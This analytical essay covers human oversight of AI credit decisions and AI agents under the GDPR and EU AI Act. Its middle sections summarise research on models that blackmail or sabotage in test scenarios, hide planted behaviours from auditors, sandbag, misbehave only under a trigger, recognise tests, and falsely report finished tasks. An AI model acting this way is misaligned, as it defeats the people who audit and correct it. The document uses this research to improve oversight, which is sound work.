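The officer may become a liability sponge, blamed for other people's choices. M.C. Elish uses the related term "moral crumple zone" because the person who takes the blame protects the technology and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion concerned the pilots'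 errors, although years of flying with automation had left them little practice for the situation they suddenly faced.

If the nurse complains, the lender's records will show that an officer had full authority to approve her loan and did not. They may not show that the officer had 300 other files that day, or that the model had been right on the previous hundred. A lender that wants to assign responsibility fairly should record the officer's workload and her results on planted files alongside the decision. If the lender knew that the officer caught only one error in five and kept her in the role anyway, the people who designed the review are mainly responsible for the failure.

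### The case for better review

Poor results in existing experiments don't prove that review has to be poor. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* cites child welfare professionals in the UK who corrected mistaken algorithmic advice, and argues for testing oversight much as companies already test AI. It also reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard bad recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Telling officers to be more careful, or giving them more of the same practice, is therefore unlikely to be enough.

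The EDPS similarly regards many common assumptions about human monitoring as overly optimistic, but concludes that organisations should improve the design of oversight rather than abandon it. In their longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues recommend guidelines on when to override the AI, a way for people to record why they did so, and monitoring of the final decisions for bias. Professionals they interviewed had complained that they never found out whether their decisions were right. A loan officer, for example, usually gets no feedback on a refusal, so she can't learn from the refusals that were mistakes.

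All these measures cost money, and the lender should test whether they work. If officers still introduce more errors than they remove after being given more time, better information and regular feedback, the lender has a good reason to stop reviewing ordinary files, though it would still have to provide the review that the law requires.

Another reply to Green is that review has always had purposes besides reducing errors. *Better Together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, links human oversight to accountability and empathy as well as preventing discrimination. The condition about catch rates leaves out these purposes.

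The argument from dignity supports having officers talk to the applicants who object, but it is a poor argument for having an officer silently check 10,000 files. Those applicants get no hearing, because they never speak to the officer and may not know she exists. If her checks also add 18 errors a day, an appeal to dignity doesn't justify them.

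## Measuring how far oversight of training governs individual decisions

If officers who check ordinary files add more errors than they remove, the lender will want to rely on its training team instead. But control through training can also fail, so the lender should measure it as strictly as it measures the officers' checks. When the nurse complains in October, the lender has to work out whether anything the team wrote in March affected the decision to refuse her.

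Most of the evidence comes from language models, because some developers have published long specifications that outsiders can test the models against. This evidence applies directly to a lender that uses a language model to read bank statements or decide applications. The lender in this example uses a conventional statistical model, which is easier to test but has several of the same problems.

### From a sentence in March to a refusal in October

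The lender's specification requires that a temporary fall in income count for little. To help the nurse, that requirement has to be turned into a training signal, such as labelled examples or a penalty for refusing people whose income recovered. Training then has to produce a model that treats such applicants as intended, including those who weren't in the training data. In October, the lender has to run that model on accurate information about her. A fault at any of these steps can prevent the requirement from affecting her decision as intended.

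The sentence itself may be unclear. It doesn't settle whether nine months is temporary, and another part of the specification may call for caution about unstable incomes. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for problems like this in OpenAI's published specification. They used language models to write more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two reasonable values. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board a 50 per cent saving, with no caveats. Where five OpenAI models differed most in their answers, three AI judges found all five answers doubtful or in breach of the specification 9.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent where the models largely agreed. When the researchers read such cases, they found principles that contradicted each other or had more than one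 reasonable meaning. Any two judges agreed only about 70 per cent of the time, often because they read the wording differently.

These requests were deliberately awkward, so the percentages aren't estimates of everyday failure rates. But the lender could use the same method by training five versions of its model from different random starting points and looking at the applications on which they disagree. If many of those applications involve a recent fall in income, the specification and the data don't determine how the model treats it, and the nurse's result depends partly on which version the lender happened to release.

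A clear sentence can still lead to a poor training signal. The lender's old records may not show whether a fall in income was temporary, so the team might use a stand-in, such as a full salary in the latest month. If the nurse applies two weeks after returning to work, her first full salary won't have arrived yet, so the model would treat her income as still low, as the team trained it to do.

Reading the training data won't always reveal a problem. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature* in 2026, describes an experiment in which researchers had a badly behaved language model write sequences of numbers, then removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining numbers could still make it behave badly. A lender that uses one model to generate training examples for another should therefore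 record where each example came from.

Training can also change far more than the team intended. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a set of unrelated questions, for example by praising Nazi ideology. The original model gave no such answers, and training on secure code did not have this effect. Someone who checked only whether the model had learned its task would have missed the harmful answers.

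Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, repeated this kind of training with eight models and thirteen datasets, and measured eight types of bad behaviour separately. Models with almost the same overall rate of bad behaviour could differ a lot in which types they showed. The lender also has reason to look beyond its total error rate, because if it retrains the model to help people returning from leave, the total may stay at 2 per cent while the errors move to another group, such as people who have just changed jobs.

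Finally, the system can change after release without any retraining. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok made frequent antisemitic comments after an unauthorised change to its system prompt, the instructions a language model receives with each conversation. Chan mentions the case in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* because a description of the developer's safety measures, published a month later, still covered no safeguard against such changes. In the lender's case, a bank might start labelling parental benefit as "other income" in the data it sends. The nurse's result could then be different even though the model was identical to the one the committee approved.

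### How closely models follow their specifications

The two most detailed published specifications are OpenAI's Model Spec and *Claude's Constitution*, in which Anthropic describes how its model Claude should behave. *Claude's Constitution* warns that training is difficult and that Claude might not always behave as the document describes.

Three teams have tested GPT-4o and a newer OpenAI model against the Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, used 596 short, everyday conversations covering 225 of the Model Spec's clauses. They work on the Model Spec at OpenAI, and they used another OpenAI model as the grader. The audit in *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* broke the Model Spec into 197 testable rules and used an AI agent to pressure the models over several turns. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, calculated separate results for the rules the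 Model Spec treats as mandatory. The last row below covers their plain and adversarial questions, which they put to both models.

| Type of test | GPT-4o failed | Newer model failed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday conversations | 28% | 13% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) |
| Pressure over several turns | 11.7% | 3.6% (GPT-5.2) |
| Mandatory rules, plain and adversarial questions | 41.5% | 31.7% (GPT-5.5) |

GPT-4o failed about one time in nine on one test and about two times in five on the other. It did worse in everyday conversations than under pressure, probably in part because the tests were scored differently. Guo and Wolfe counted a grade of 5 out of 7 as a failure, while the second audit counted only violations that survived a further check. Neither figure measures how often GPT-4o breaks the rules in ordinary use. Guo and Wolfe caution against taking their scores too seriously, because they didn't weight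 them by importance or by how often each situation arises.

The score also depends on which model judges the answers. When Rhodes and Singer had three models grade the same stored answers, GPT-4o's failure rate on mandatory rules was 22.5, 35.0 or 42.5 per cent. But the three judges ranked the tested models in nearly the same order. A lender can therefore use a test like this to choose between two versions of a model, but shouldn't quote the score to a regulator as a failure rate.

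The newer model did better in all three tests. On Anthropic's constitution, the second audit found that violations fell from 15.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. The remaining failures across both companies' models included invented figures that looked precise, which should concern a lender that wants a language model to explain its loan refusals. *SpecEval* (Ahmed et al., 2026) tested 16 models and found gaps of up to 20 per cent between providers in how consistently their models met their own guidelines, even when each provider's own model was the judge.

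Following a developer's specification is also different from following the law. Rhodes and Singer ran the same test on statutes and financial rules. GPT-4o scored 0.71 out of 1 on the developers' specifications but only 0.46 on laws about AI transparency. Many legal duties couldn't be tested this way. In the financial conduct rules, an AI system could meet or break only about a quarter of the obligations in a single answer or action, because most of them bind the firm. A lender whose AI system scored perfectly would still have to show that it met the other obligations.

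### Whether the training caused the improvement

Newer models might score better because developers trained them on the specification, because training improved in general, or because the models recognise tests. The second audit could not separate these explanations. Experiments that change only the training data provide better evidence.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime, and it did so 22 per cent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with more such examples to about 1 per cent.

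Their best training set, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice, was much less like the test. It achieved the same improvement with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and the model trained on it also did best in a broader assessment. When the researchers left out one step in building the set, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate rose to 19 per cent. Here, people controlled what went into training, and their choices changed the model's behaviour in situations the examples didn't cover. The model's initial training predated the publication of these scenarios, so it can't have memorised them, although it might still have detected that they were artificial.

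In the same experiments, training on near-copies of the test reduced the measured rate but did not improve the model's results in a separate automated audit. The lender should therefore keep its test files away from the people who prepare the training data, and keep a second set of tests that looks quite different. In a follow-up in the summer of 2026, Anthropic described substantial progress on the original blackmail tests but still found concerning behaviour in new simulated settings.

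### Looking for a planted flaw

The tests so far start from a known rule, but an auditor may also have to find a flaw that nobody has described. Researchers measure how well auditors do this by planting a flaw in a model and asking someone who doesn't know about it to investigate.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving in to users too easily, and trained them not to admit it. An AI investigator had ten guesses at each model's behaviour. It found the behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time when it could only chat with the model, and 58.0 per cent with the best additional tool, which generated many varied prompts. With that tool, it succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. But the tool helped little with models that had learned from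 demonstrations and received the stronger training against confessing. The investigator was a fairly small model, so a better one might find more, but an auditor still can't assume that a method that worked on one model will work on another.

People can find what automated summaries miss. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues describe an exercise at Anthropic with five models, three of which they had trained to openly sabotage the company's work. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. A human auditor used these to classify all five models correctly within two hours, but the agent's own reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but lost the evidence when it combined thousands of them. If the lender's managers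 see only monthly averages, someone should also read the worst cases.

Auditors do worse when a model's makers want to deceive them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues report that a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute correctly classified only one of five models, and two of five once it had more ways to examine them.

The resources an auditor needs depend on the fault they are looking for. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data and had a program estimate how differently each one treated two groups. The estimates improved mainly with more test queries and computing power, and less with access to the inside of the classifier. But that access was decisive when they tried to detect a company that cheats by reporting the model's answer to a different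 input. So an auditor who trusts the company mostly needs plenty of data, while one who doesn't should insist on examining the model directly. They also mention an earlier exercise in which a team with access to a language model's training data and internal numbers found its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

### What a clean audit leaves open

Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 applications through the lender's model and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^3,000. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives:

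*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.001

The auditor can therefore put a 95 per cent upper bound of about 0.1 per cent on the failure rate, which still allows ten failures a day at the lender. Dividing three by the number of tests is a quick way to get the same bound. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about 30,000 clean tests.

All ten failures could also fall on one group. If 200 of each day's applicants have recently returned from parental leave, a random sample of 3,000 files will contain about 60 of them. If the auditor finds no failures among those 60, the upper bound on the group's failure rate is nearly 5 per cent, which still allows about ten failures a day. Testing 3,000 applications from the group without finding a failure would lower that bound to 0.1 per cent, but the auditor would have to select them deliberately, because it would take a random sample of about 150,000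 files to include that many.

The audit counts only the failures that someone recognises. If the auditor relies on officers to spot wrongful refusals among the test results, and they notice 40 per cent of them, the upper bound rises to 0.25 per cent, or 25 failures a day. Testing many versions also raises the chance that a faulty model passes. A model that fails one application in 1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of passing the audit. If the team tests twenty such models on fresh files and releases whichever one passes, the chance that at least one passes by luck is 64 per cent.

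These calculations also assume that the test files are a random sample of the applications the lender will receive. If they aren't, the bound can be badly wrong however many files the auditor tests. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues showed this in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) by training GPT-4o on a mixture of the insecure code from the earlier experiment and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, but the rate rose to 25.0 per cent when the researchers told it to format its answers as a piece of code. In a separate experiment, a model trained first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations could pass the standard test and still misbehave when a question resembled the code.

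The lender could have a much more ordinary version of this problem. Suppose one application in fifty comes through a new comparison website that records leave in a different field, and the model gets a quarter of those applications wrong. If all the auditor's test files came from last year, before the website existed, the audit could find no errors even though the lender was making 50 wrong decisions a day.

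A language model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic reported in a June 2026 system card, the safety report that developers publish with a model, that Claude Sonnet 5's outputs identified the situation as a test significantly more often than earlier models' outputs did. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), also describes more signs of test awareness. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) found that newer Claude models misbehaved less in a repeated test, but their outputs also identified it as a test more often. It's therefore hard to know how much of an improvement would carry over to real use. A conventional credit model can't detect a test, so this problem arises only for a lender that uses a language model.

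The lender can reduce these problems by drawing the test files from current applications and sending them through the same channels, in the same format, as other applications. It should keep testing after release, because next month's applicants may differ from this month's.

### What New York's audits miss

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

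The law leaves the scope of the audit unclear. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that auditors may examine the tool alone, the whole hiring process or some part of it. Suppose the software ranks men and women equally, but recruiters then reject everyone with a gap in their CV. An audit of the software alone would miss this. The law also requires comparisons only by sex and race or ethnicity, so an auditor could comply without checking how the tool treats people returning from leave.

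Even the required comparison can miss a large difference. For tools that give each candidate a score, the city proposed comparing the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023), a critique of these measures, argues that they cannot reliably detect bias because they ignore the rest of the distribution. For example, 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women might score above the median, so the comparison would show no difference. But if the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those 20, no woman gets an interview.

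The rules also largely let the auditor decide how to examine the tool and what evidence to collect. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list data reliability among the challenges they met while building software for these audits. Even a financially independent auditor can depend on the employer for every record. If the employer leaves out candidates whom the tool rejected early, the auditor may have no way of knowing.

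Many employers may never have commissioned an audit. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites figures showing that only nineteen audits linked to the law appeared in its first six months. Some employers may not have used such tools, or may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of the law and called it "ineffective" in December 2025. The Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, while the city's own agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The agency had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed that they used AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent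 Bronx (2025) reproduced.

A lender that wants its audits to be credible should therefore let the auditor choose the cases and follow them from application to final decision. It should also give the auditor the complete list of applications to check whether any are missing.

### Linking a training record to a class of decisions

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the lender's rule on temporary falls in income governed the decisions it was meant to govern in October. A folder of specifications and meeting minutes wouldn't be enough. The auditor would need:

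1. **The rule as it stood at the time,** with a definition of the applications it covers. The lender must have written the definition before seeing the results, or it could leave out the awkward cases afterwards.
2. **The changes the team made to carry out the rule,** and a comparison model trained without them. Kutasov and colleagues used this method when they left out one step of their data preparation and the failure rate rose.
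3. **Test results for this class of applications,** on files the team didn't use in training. The auditor should have chosen some of the files, and should know how many there were and who judged the answers.
4. **A log that connects each real decision to the exact system that made it,** including the version of the model, the cut-off, any prompt and the format of the incoming data. Rhodes and Singer kept the full text behind every grade, so that others could grade the answers again. For language models, Chan suggests a technical method of proving to outsiders that the prompt in use matches the published one.
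5. **A random sample of October's real decisions in this class,** which officers decide again without seeing the model's answer.

The comparison model is the item a lender is most likely to lack. Suppose that model refuses 240 of 1,000 test applicants whose income fell and then recovered, while the released model refuses 60. The team's changes then made a large difference to the decisions the rule covers. If both models refuse 240, the records show that people worked on the problem, but their work had no visible effect on the number of refusals.

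The real decisions then have to match the test results. If the released model refused 6 per cent of these applicants in testing but 15 per cent in October, the auditor should use the log to check whether the two groups of applicants differed or the system has changed since its release. When the nurse complains, the lender can also use the log to rerun her application, with one fact changed, on the exact version that refused her.

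## Overseeing AI agents, whose separate actions are too many to review

The lender's log is useful because each applicant gets one decision, so an auditor knows which event to look up. An AI agent plans its own route to a goal and takes a series of actions along the way, which leaves many more events to examine. Suppose the lender replaces its model with an agent that requests missing payslips, looks up employers, writes to applicants and finally approves or refuses them, taking about 60 steps per application, or 600,000 a day. If a person needed 33 seconds to approve each step, the lender would need about 690 full-time reviewers, compared with 208 to read every file. The agent would also spend most of its time waiting for approval.

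Article 22 of the GDPR still applies to the final refusal, as it would with any other system. But an officer who reviews only the refusal can't prevent the agent's earlier steps. By then the agent may have written to the nurse's employer to ask about her leave, and nobody can take that letter back.

Checking totals has a similar problem. Baum and colleagues, who defend anticipatory oversight of agents, give the example of a secretary agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group, drafting routine replies, scheduling meetings and declining low-priority requests. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a good reason, such as a slot that is already taken. Over a week, though, it disproportionately refuses students who want supervision, because they tend to ask at short notice. The head of the group would never have accepted that pattern but could not see it in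 any single refusal, and by the time a weekly total shows it, the students have missed their meetings.

### What people do with an agent's requests

Most of the evidence on approving agents' actions comes from software development, where agents often ask permission before running a command or changing a file. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But when Claude presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39 per cent of the time. People may find it easier to disagree with a plan because they can see where it leads.

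*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. To measure what people miss when approving actions, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding task and replace one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers stopped it. The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 89.6 per cent.

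The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making the classifier the default. Simon Willison, a programmer, agreed that constant approval doesn't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the classifier still let 11 per cent of the commands through.

Developers' own accounts are a little more reassuring. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues surveyed practitioners who use agents. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully and 20.6 per cent said they approved them by default. About three-quarters said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Users seem to change how they oversee an agent as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about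 20 per cent of sessions, and the share grows with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But experienced users also interrupt agents more often (*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2026).

Even an attentive person can't judge a request that doesn't explain what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

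Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether better requests help. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent builds a file from raw invoice rows, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file. Each of 80 participants judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions:

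| What participants saw | Unsafe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary prompt | 55.0% | 16.3 seconds |
| The instructions and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 33.2 seconds |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Still, people did much better when they knew the history, though they took twice as long. The lender can't spend 33 seconds on each of 600,000 actions, and even if it could, its reviewers might approve a quarter of the bad ones. It would do better to show reviewers far fewer requests with much more information about each, but somebody has to decide beforehand which requests to show.

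### Writing an agenda for the agent

Baum and colleagues want the person who delegates the work to make that decision in a written "normative agenda". For the secretary agent, the agenda might contain:

- the purposes of the work, such as answering routine messages and keeping the calendar manageable
- limits on its authority, for example that it may decline meetings but may not send out unpublished manuscripts
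- considerations to weigh when the rules don't settle a case, such as the group head's commitment to her students
- conditions for handing control back to her, such as an unfamiliar kind of request or a run of refusals to one group.

Much of this comes from roles she already has. As a supervisor she owes her students time, and as an employee she must keep some work confidential. These are distal reasons, like most of the contents of a specification.

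The agenda has no effect unless something makes the agent follow it. Training can make the agent respond to the reasons in the agenda, software inside the agent can block certain actions, and controls outside the agent, such as restricted accounts and alarms, can stop it or alert a person.

She then repeatedly specifies the agenda, lets the agent act, and inspects what it did. On Friday she sees how many students it turned away and realises that she had always put students first but had never written that down. She adds the rule, and the agent follows it the next week. Inspection can also show her where two of her commitments conflict, and it gives affected people a chance to object.

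For the cycle to work, the system has to meet three demands. The agenda must be *articulable*, so that she can express reasons and exceptions as well as rules. For example, she might want the agent to decline unsolicited media requests, except from an old collaborator who is writing as a journalist. The agent's behaviour must be *inspectable*, so that she can compare a week of actions with the agenda. A million machine-readable justifications would not help, because she couldn't read them. And the agenda must be *modifiable*, so that her changes reliably reach the agent before the next inspection.

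Baum and colleagues also sort failures by the point at which the cycle breaks. The examples here apply their four types to the neglected students:

| Type of failure | Example | Who has to answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | She never wrote that students come first | The group head |
| Translation | She wrote it, but the system reduced it to a keyword that most students don't use | The provider |
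| Compliance | The system represented the rule correctly, but the agent turned the students away anyway | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody compared the week's actions with the agenda | The group head, or the provider if the records were unreadable |

Answering for a harm, in their sense, means owing the affected people an explanation, which is different from being to blame. The group head might justify what happened, or admit that the agenda was wrong but explain why she couldn't have known. Baum and colleagues call this answerability *strict* because she owes the explanation even if she did everything properly.

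The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that people can't answer for a harm they had no chance to avoid. Maximilian Kiener, one of Baum's co-authors, replies that she had an earlier chance, when she could take precautions against that type of harm. This is a good reason for her to explain herself to a student. It doesn't settle who should compensate the student, which Baum and colleagues treat as a separate question.

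They also limit their analysis to one person supervising one or more agents, and acknowledge that it needs more work before it covers institutions. That is a serious gap for anyone relying on it under the AI Act, since many deployers are companies. At the lender, one department might write the agenda, another inspect the logs and a third manage the budget, and each could expect another to explain why the nurse was refused.

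### Testing the agenda against Article 14

The secretary agent probably isn't a high-risk system, but the lender's loan agent would be, so Article 14 would apply to it once the rules take effect. Baum and colleagues match their three demands to the abilities that Article 14(4) requires overseers to have.

The most convincing of the proposed pairings matches inspectability to understanding the system and monitoring it for anomalies. An agent's anomalies are often patterns across many actions, and someone who reads the week's records following an agenda has a reasonable chance of seeing them.

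Articulability only partly serves its intended purpose of helping overseers interpret the output correctly. An officer can learn from a clear agenda what the agent should have done with the nurse's application. But to interpret the refusal, she also needs to know what the agent actually did, and she depends on the records for that.

Modifiability is an even weaker match for the powers to override an output and stop the system. Changing the agenda on Friday doesn't reverse the refusal the nurse received on Tuesday. Baum and colleagues therefore add the outside controls, including alarms and hand-offs to a person, which provide most of these powers. A lender with an excellent agenda but no way to interrupt the agent would still lack them. This fits their view that anticipatory oversight complements intervention during use rather than replacing it.

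The mapping leaves out one item on the list, the ability to remain aware of automation bias. Inspectors need it because they will often read the agent's own explanations. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which agents reported completing tasks that they hadn't completed. The lender's inspectors should therefore check a sample of the agent's reports against independent records, such as the mail server's list of letters sent.

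Some actions need to be reviewed before they are taken. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that later review is not enough where actions are irreversible and leave an unacceptable risk, and lists emails to third parties and financial transactions among the actions to watch. It proposes holding such an action until a person has reviewed it, while the agent continues with any work that doesn't depend on it. The lender's agent could go on analysing the nurse's bank statements while its letter to her employer waited for an officer. If one application in ten produced such a letter and an officer spent five minutes on each, the lender would need about ten officers. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) goes too far when it states that sending every action to a reviewer "satisfies the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose". The letter of Article 14 requires *effective* oversight,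 which 600,000 reflexive approvals would not provide.

Baum and colleagues make the deployer mainly responsible for the agenda, because Article 26 requires the deployer to assign the overseers. This is sensible, since the deployer also chooses the agent's tools and permissions, but it requires more of deployers than the Act clearly does. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises the Act for placing comparatively light duties on the party that may be most able to control agents in use. It's also unclear whether writing an agenda could count as a substantial modification, which would give the deployer a provider's obligations.

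Baum and colleagues conclude that deployment of a high-risk agent should wait if anticipatory oversight is necessary and current technology can't meet the three demands. They think the record of deployed agents suggests that this is the case now. Their conclusion is a moral one, and they leave open whether going ahead would also breach Article 14. The lender would lose little by waiting, because it already has a conventional model that produces one reviewable decision per applicant.

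### Why training an agent once is not enough

A provider that trains an agent carefully and then sells it has completed at most part of one round of the cycle. It wrote a specification, but for customers in general. It doesn't know what this research head owes her students, and it never sees which students the agent turned away.

Better testing before release can't fully make up for this. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that developers can't list every sequence of actions a system might take when it is built to work out new tasks for itself. They conclude that people must assess agents' actions while the agents are running. They also argue that long use of AI weakens the skills people need to do this. They therefore want developers to build in deliberate pauses, and employers to rotate reviewers and keep them in practice.

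Regular retraining comes closer to the cycle but may be too slow. Suppose the secretary agent handles 40 messages an hour, eight hours a day. If the group head can change a written rule and have the change take effect overnight, the agent will handle at most 320 more messages under the old rule. If she has to wait a month for a retrained model, it will handle about 6,400. Baum and colleagues therefore reject any system in which every revision needs a full retraining.

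A provider could do more through training by teaching the model to follow whatever agenda a deployer writes. It could test this by changing one line of an agenda, such as the priority given to students, and checking whether the model follows the change, much as the lender does with a change of policy. The deployer would make urgent changes through written rules and permissions. It would also send the provider records of cases where the agent misapplied them, for use in the next training run. These later runs would have a good chance of passing Baum and Laux's three-part test, although the first run still would not.

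### The case for evidence on every action

Some people who work on compliance think control over the agenda is the wrong focus for oversight. In *Article 14 at runtime*, an opinion post on a European Commission forum, Sirkkavaara (2026) argues that companies must show oversight of each consequential action, because an agent can do harm through steps that each look innocent. An agent allowed to read, export and delete data could pass every test before release and then steal a database by doing those three things in order. Sirkkavaara proposes that software permit each action, deny it or send it to a person, and record the reason. The post also promotes a tool for this.

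Sirkkavaara compares the idea to how banks score every transaction but show staff only a few, so a person wouldn't have to approve every action. But the theft in the example is visible only in the sequence of actions, so judging them one at a time would miss it. A score from software also counts as human oversight only if it reaches a person who can act on it.

Remy Wehrung replied on the forum that the more basic question is why anyone gave the agent those three permissions together. Wehrung thinks Article 14 should also make companies justify every authority they delegate. Sirkkavaara answered that without records of what the agent did, such a justification is "governance-by-affidavit". Each is right about what the other's approach lacks, because an inspector needs both records of the agent's individual actions and an agenda that shows what it should have done.

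A record of approval can also fail to show that anyone exercised oversight. In another forum post, *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, Phiri (2026) asks whether an organisation could show, six months later, what a person saw and whether they could have intervened at that moment. Royce Priem, who replied, thinks nobody can reconstruct this unless the system recorded it at the time. These are also personal opinions, but the advice is practical. For each letter an officer releases, the lender should record what the screen showed her and whether she could still have stopped the letter.

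### When an agenda only looks like control

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that documented agendas, inspection records and lists of revisions can create an illusion of control. They argue that three features of their account make it easier to recognise when oversight is an empty exercise: the agenda has to give reasons, inspectors have to compare whole patterns of behaviour with it, and the person in charge has to answer for harm even if she completed the paperwork. But they admit that none of these features rules this out.

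Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who don't work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond the agent's task. One group approved or denied every action. Another first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things. The group that set rules blocked about 40 per cent of the unwanted actions, compared with 60 per cent for the group that decided every time.

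The rules themselves let through few of the unwanted actions. People chose "ask" for 81 per cent of the rules, which left the decision for later, and then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions when the agent asked. The few "never" rules blocked every unwanted action they covered. Yan added some people to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, so the size of the difference between the groups is uncertain. But people in all the groups reported a high degree of control, including those who had blocked the least.

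An agenda that requires the agent to ask about everything important can therefore bring back the approval problem it was meant to solve. The lender should set some firm limits, count how often its officers refuse the agent's requests, and look at what its inspections change. If a year of monthly inspections leads to no revisions, the agenda may be unusually good, but the lender should check by planting a few bad actions in the next month's records and seeing whether the inspectors find them.

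## Putting the case together: a lender with 10,000 applications a day

The lender keeps its conventional model for now, and its compliance manager has to show that people oversee it well enough to satisfy the law. The training team gives her a specification, test reports and the minutes of each release decision. She needs to work out which duties this evidence covers and find an affordable way to meet the rest.

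### Which duties the training team can meet

The five questions have different answers under the two laws. Under data protection law, a lender with a valid exception to Article 22 must have an officer reconsider a refusal when the applicant asks. The officer reviews that one decision after the lender has sent it, and needs the power to approve the loan. The review is meant partly to correct mistakes and partly to let the applicant be heard.

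Under the AI Act, the deployer's overseers watch the whole system while it runs to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and they have the power to override a result or stop the system. Those rules won't apply to credit systems for another year, but Article 22 already applies, so the manager should organise the reconsideration of refusals first.

If the lender has reason to think that its system poses a risk as the Act defines it, it must suspend the system and inform the authorities without undue delay, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* page. No amount of training can meet this duty, so somebody at the lender needs the authority to suspend the system.

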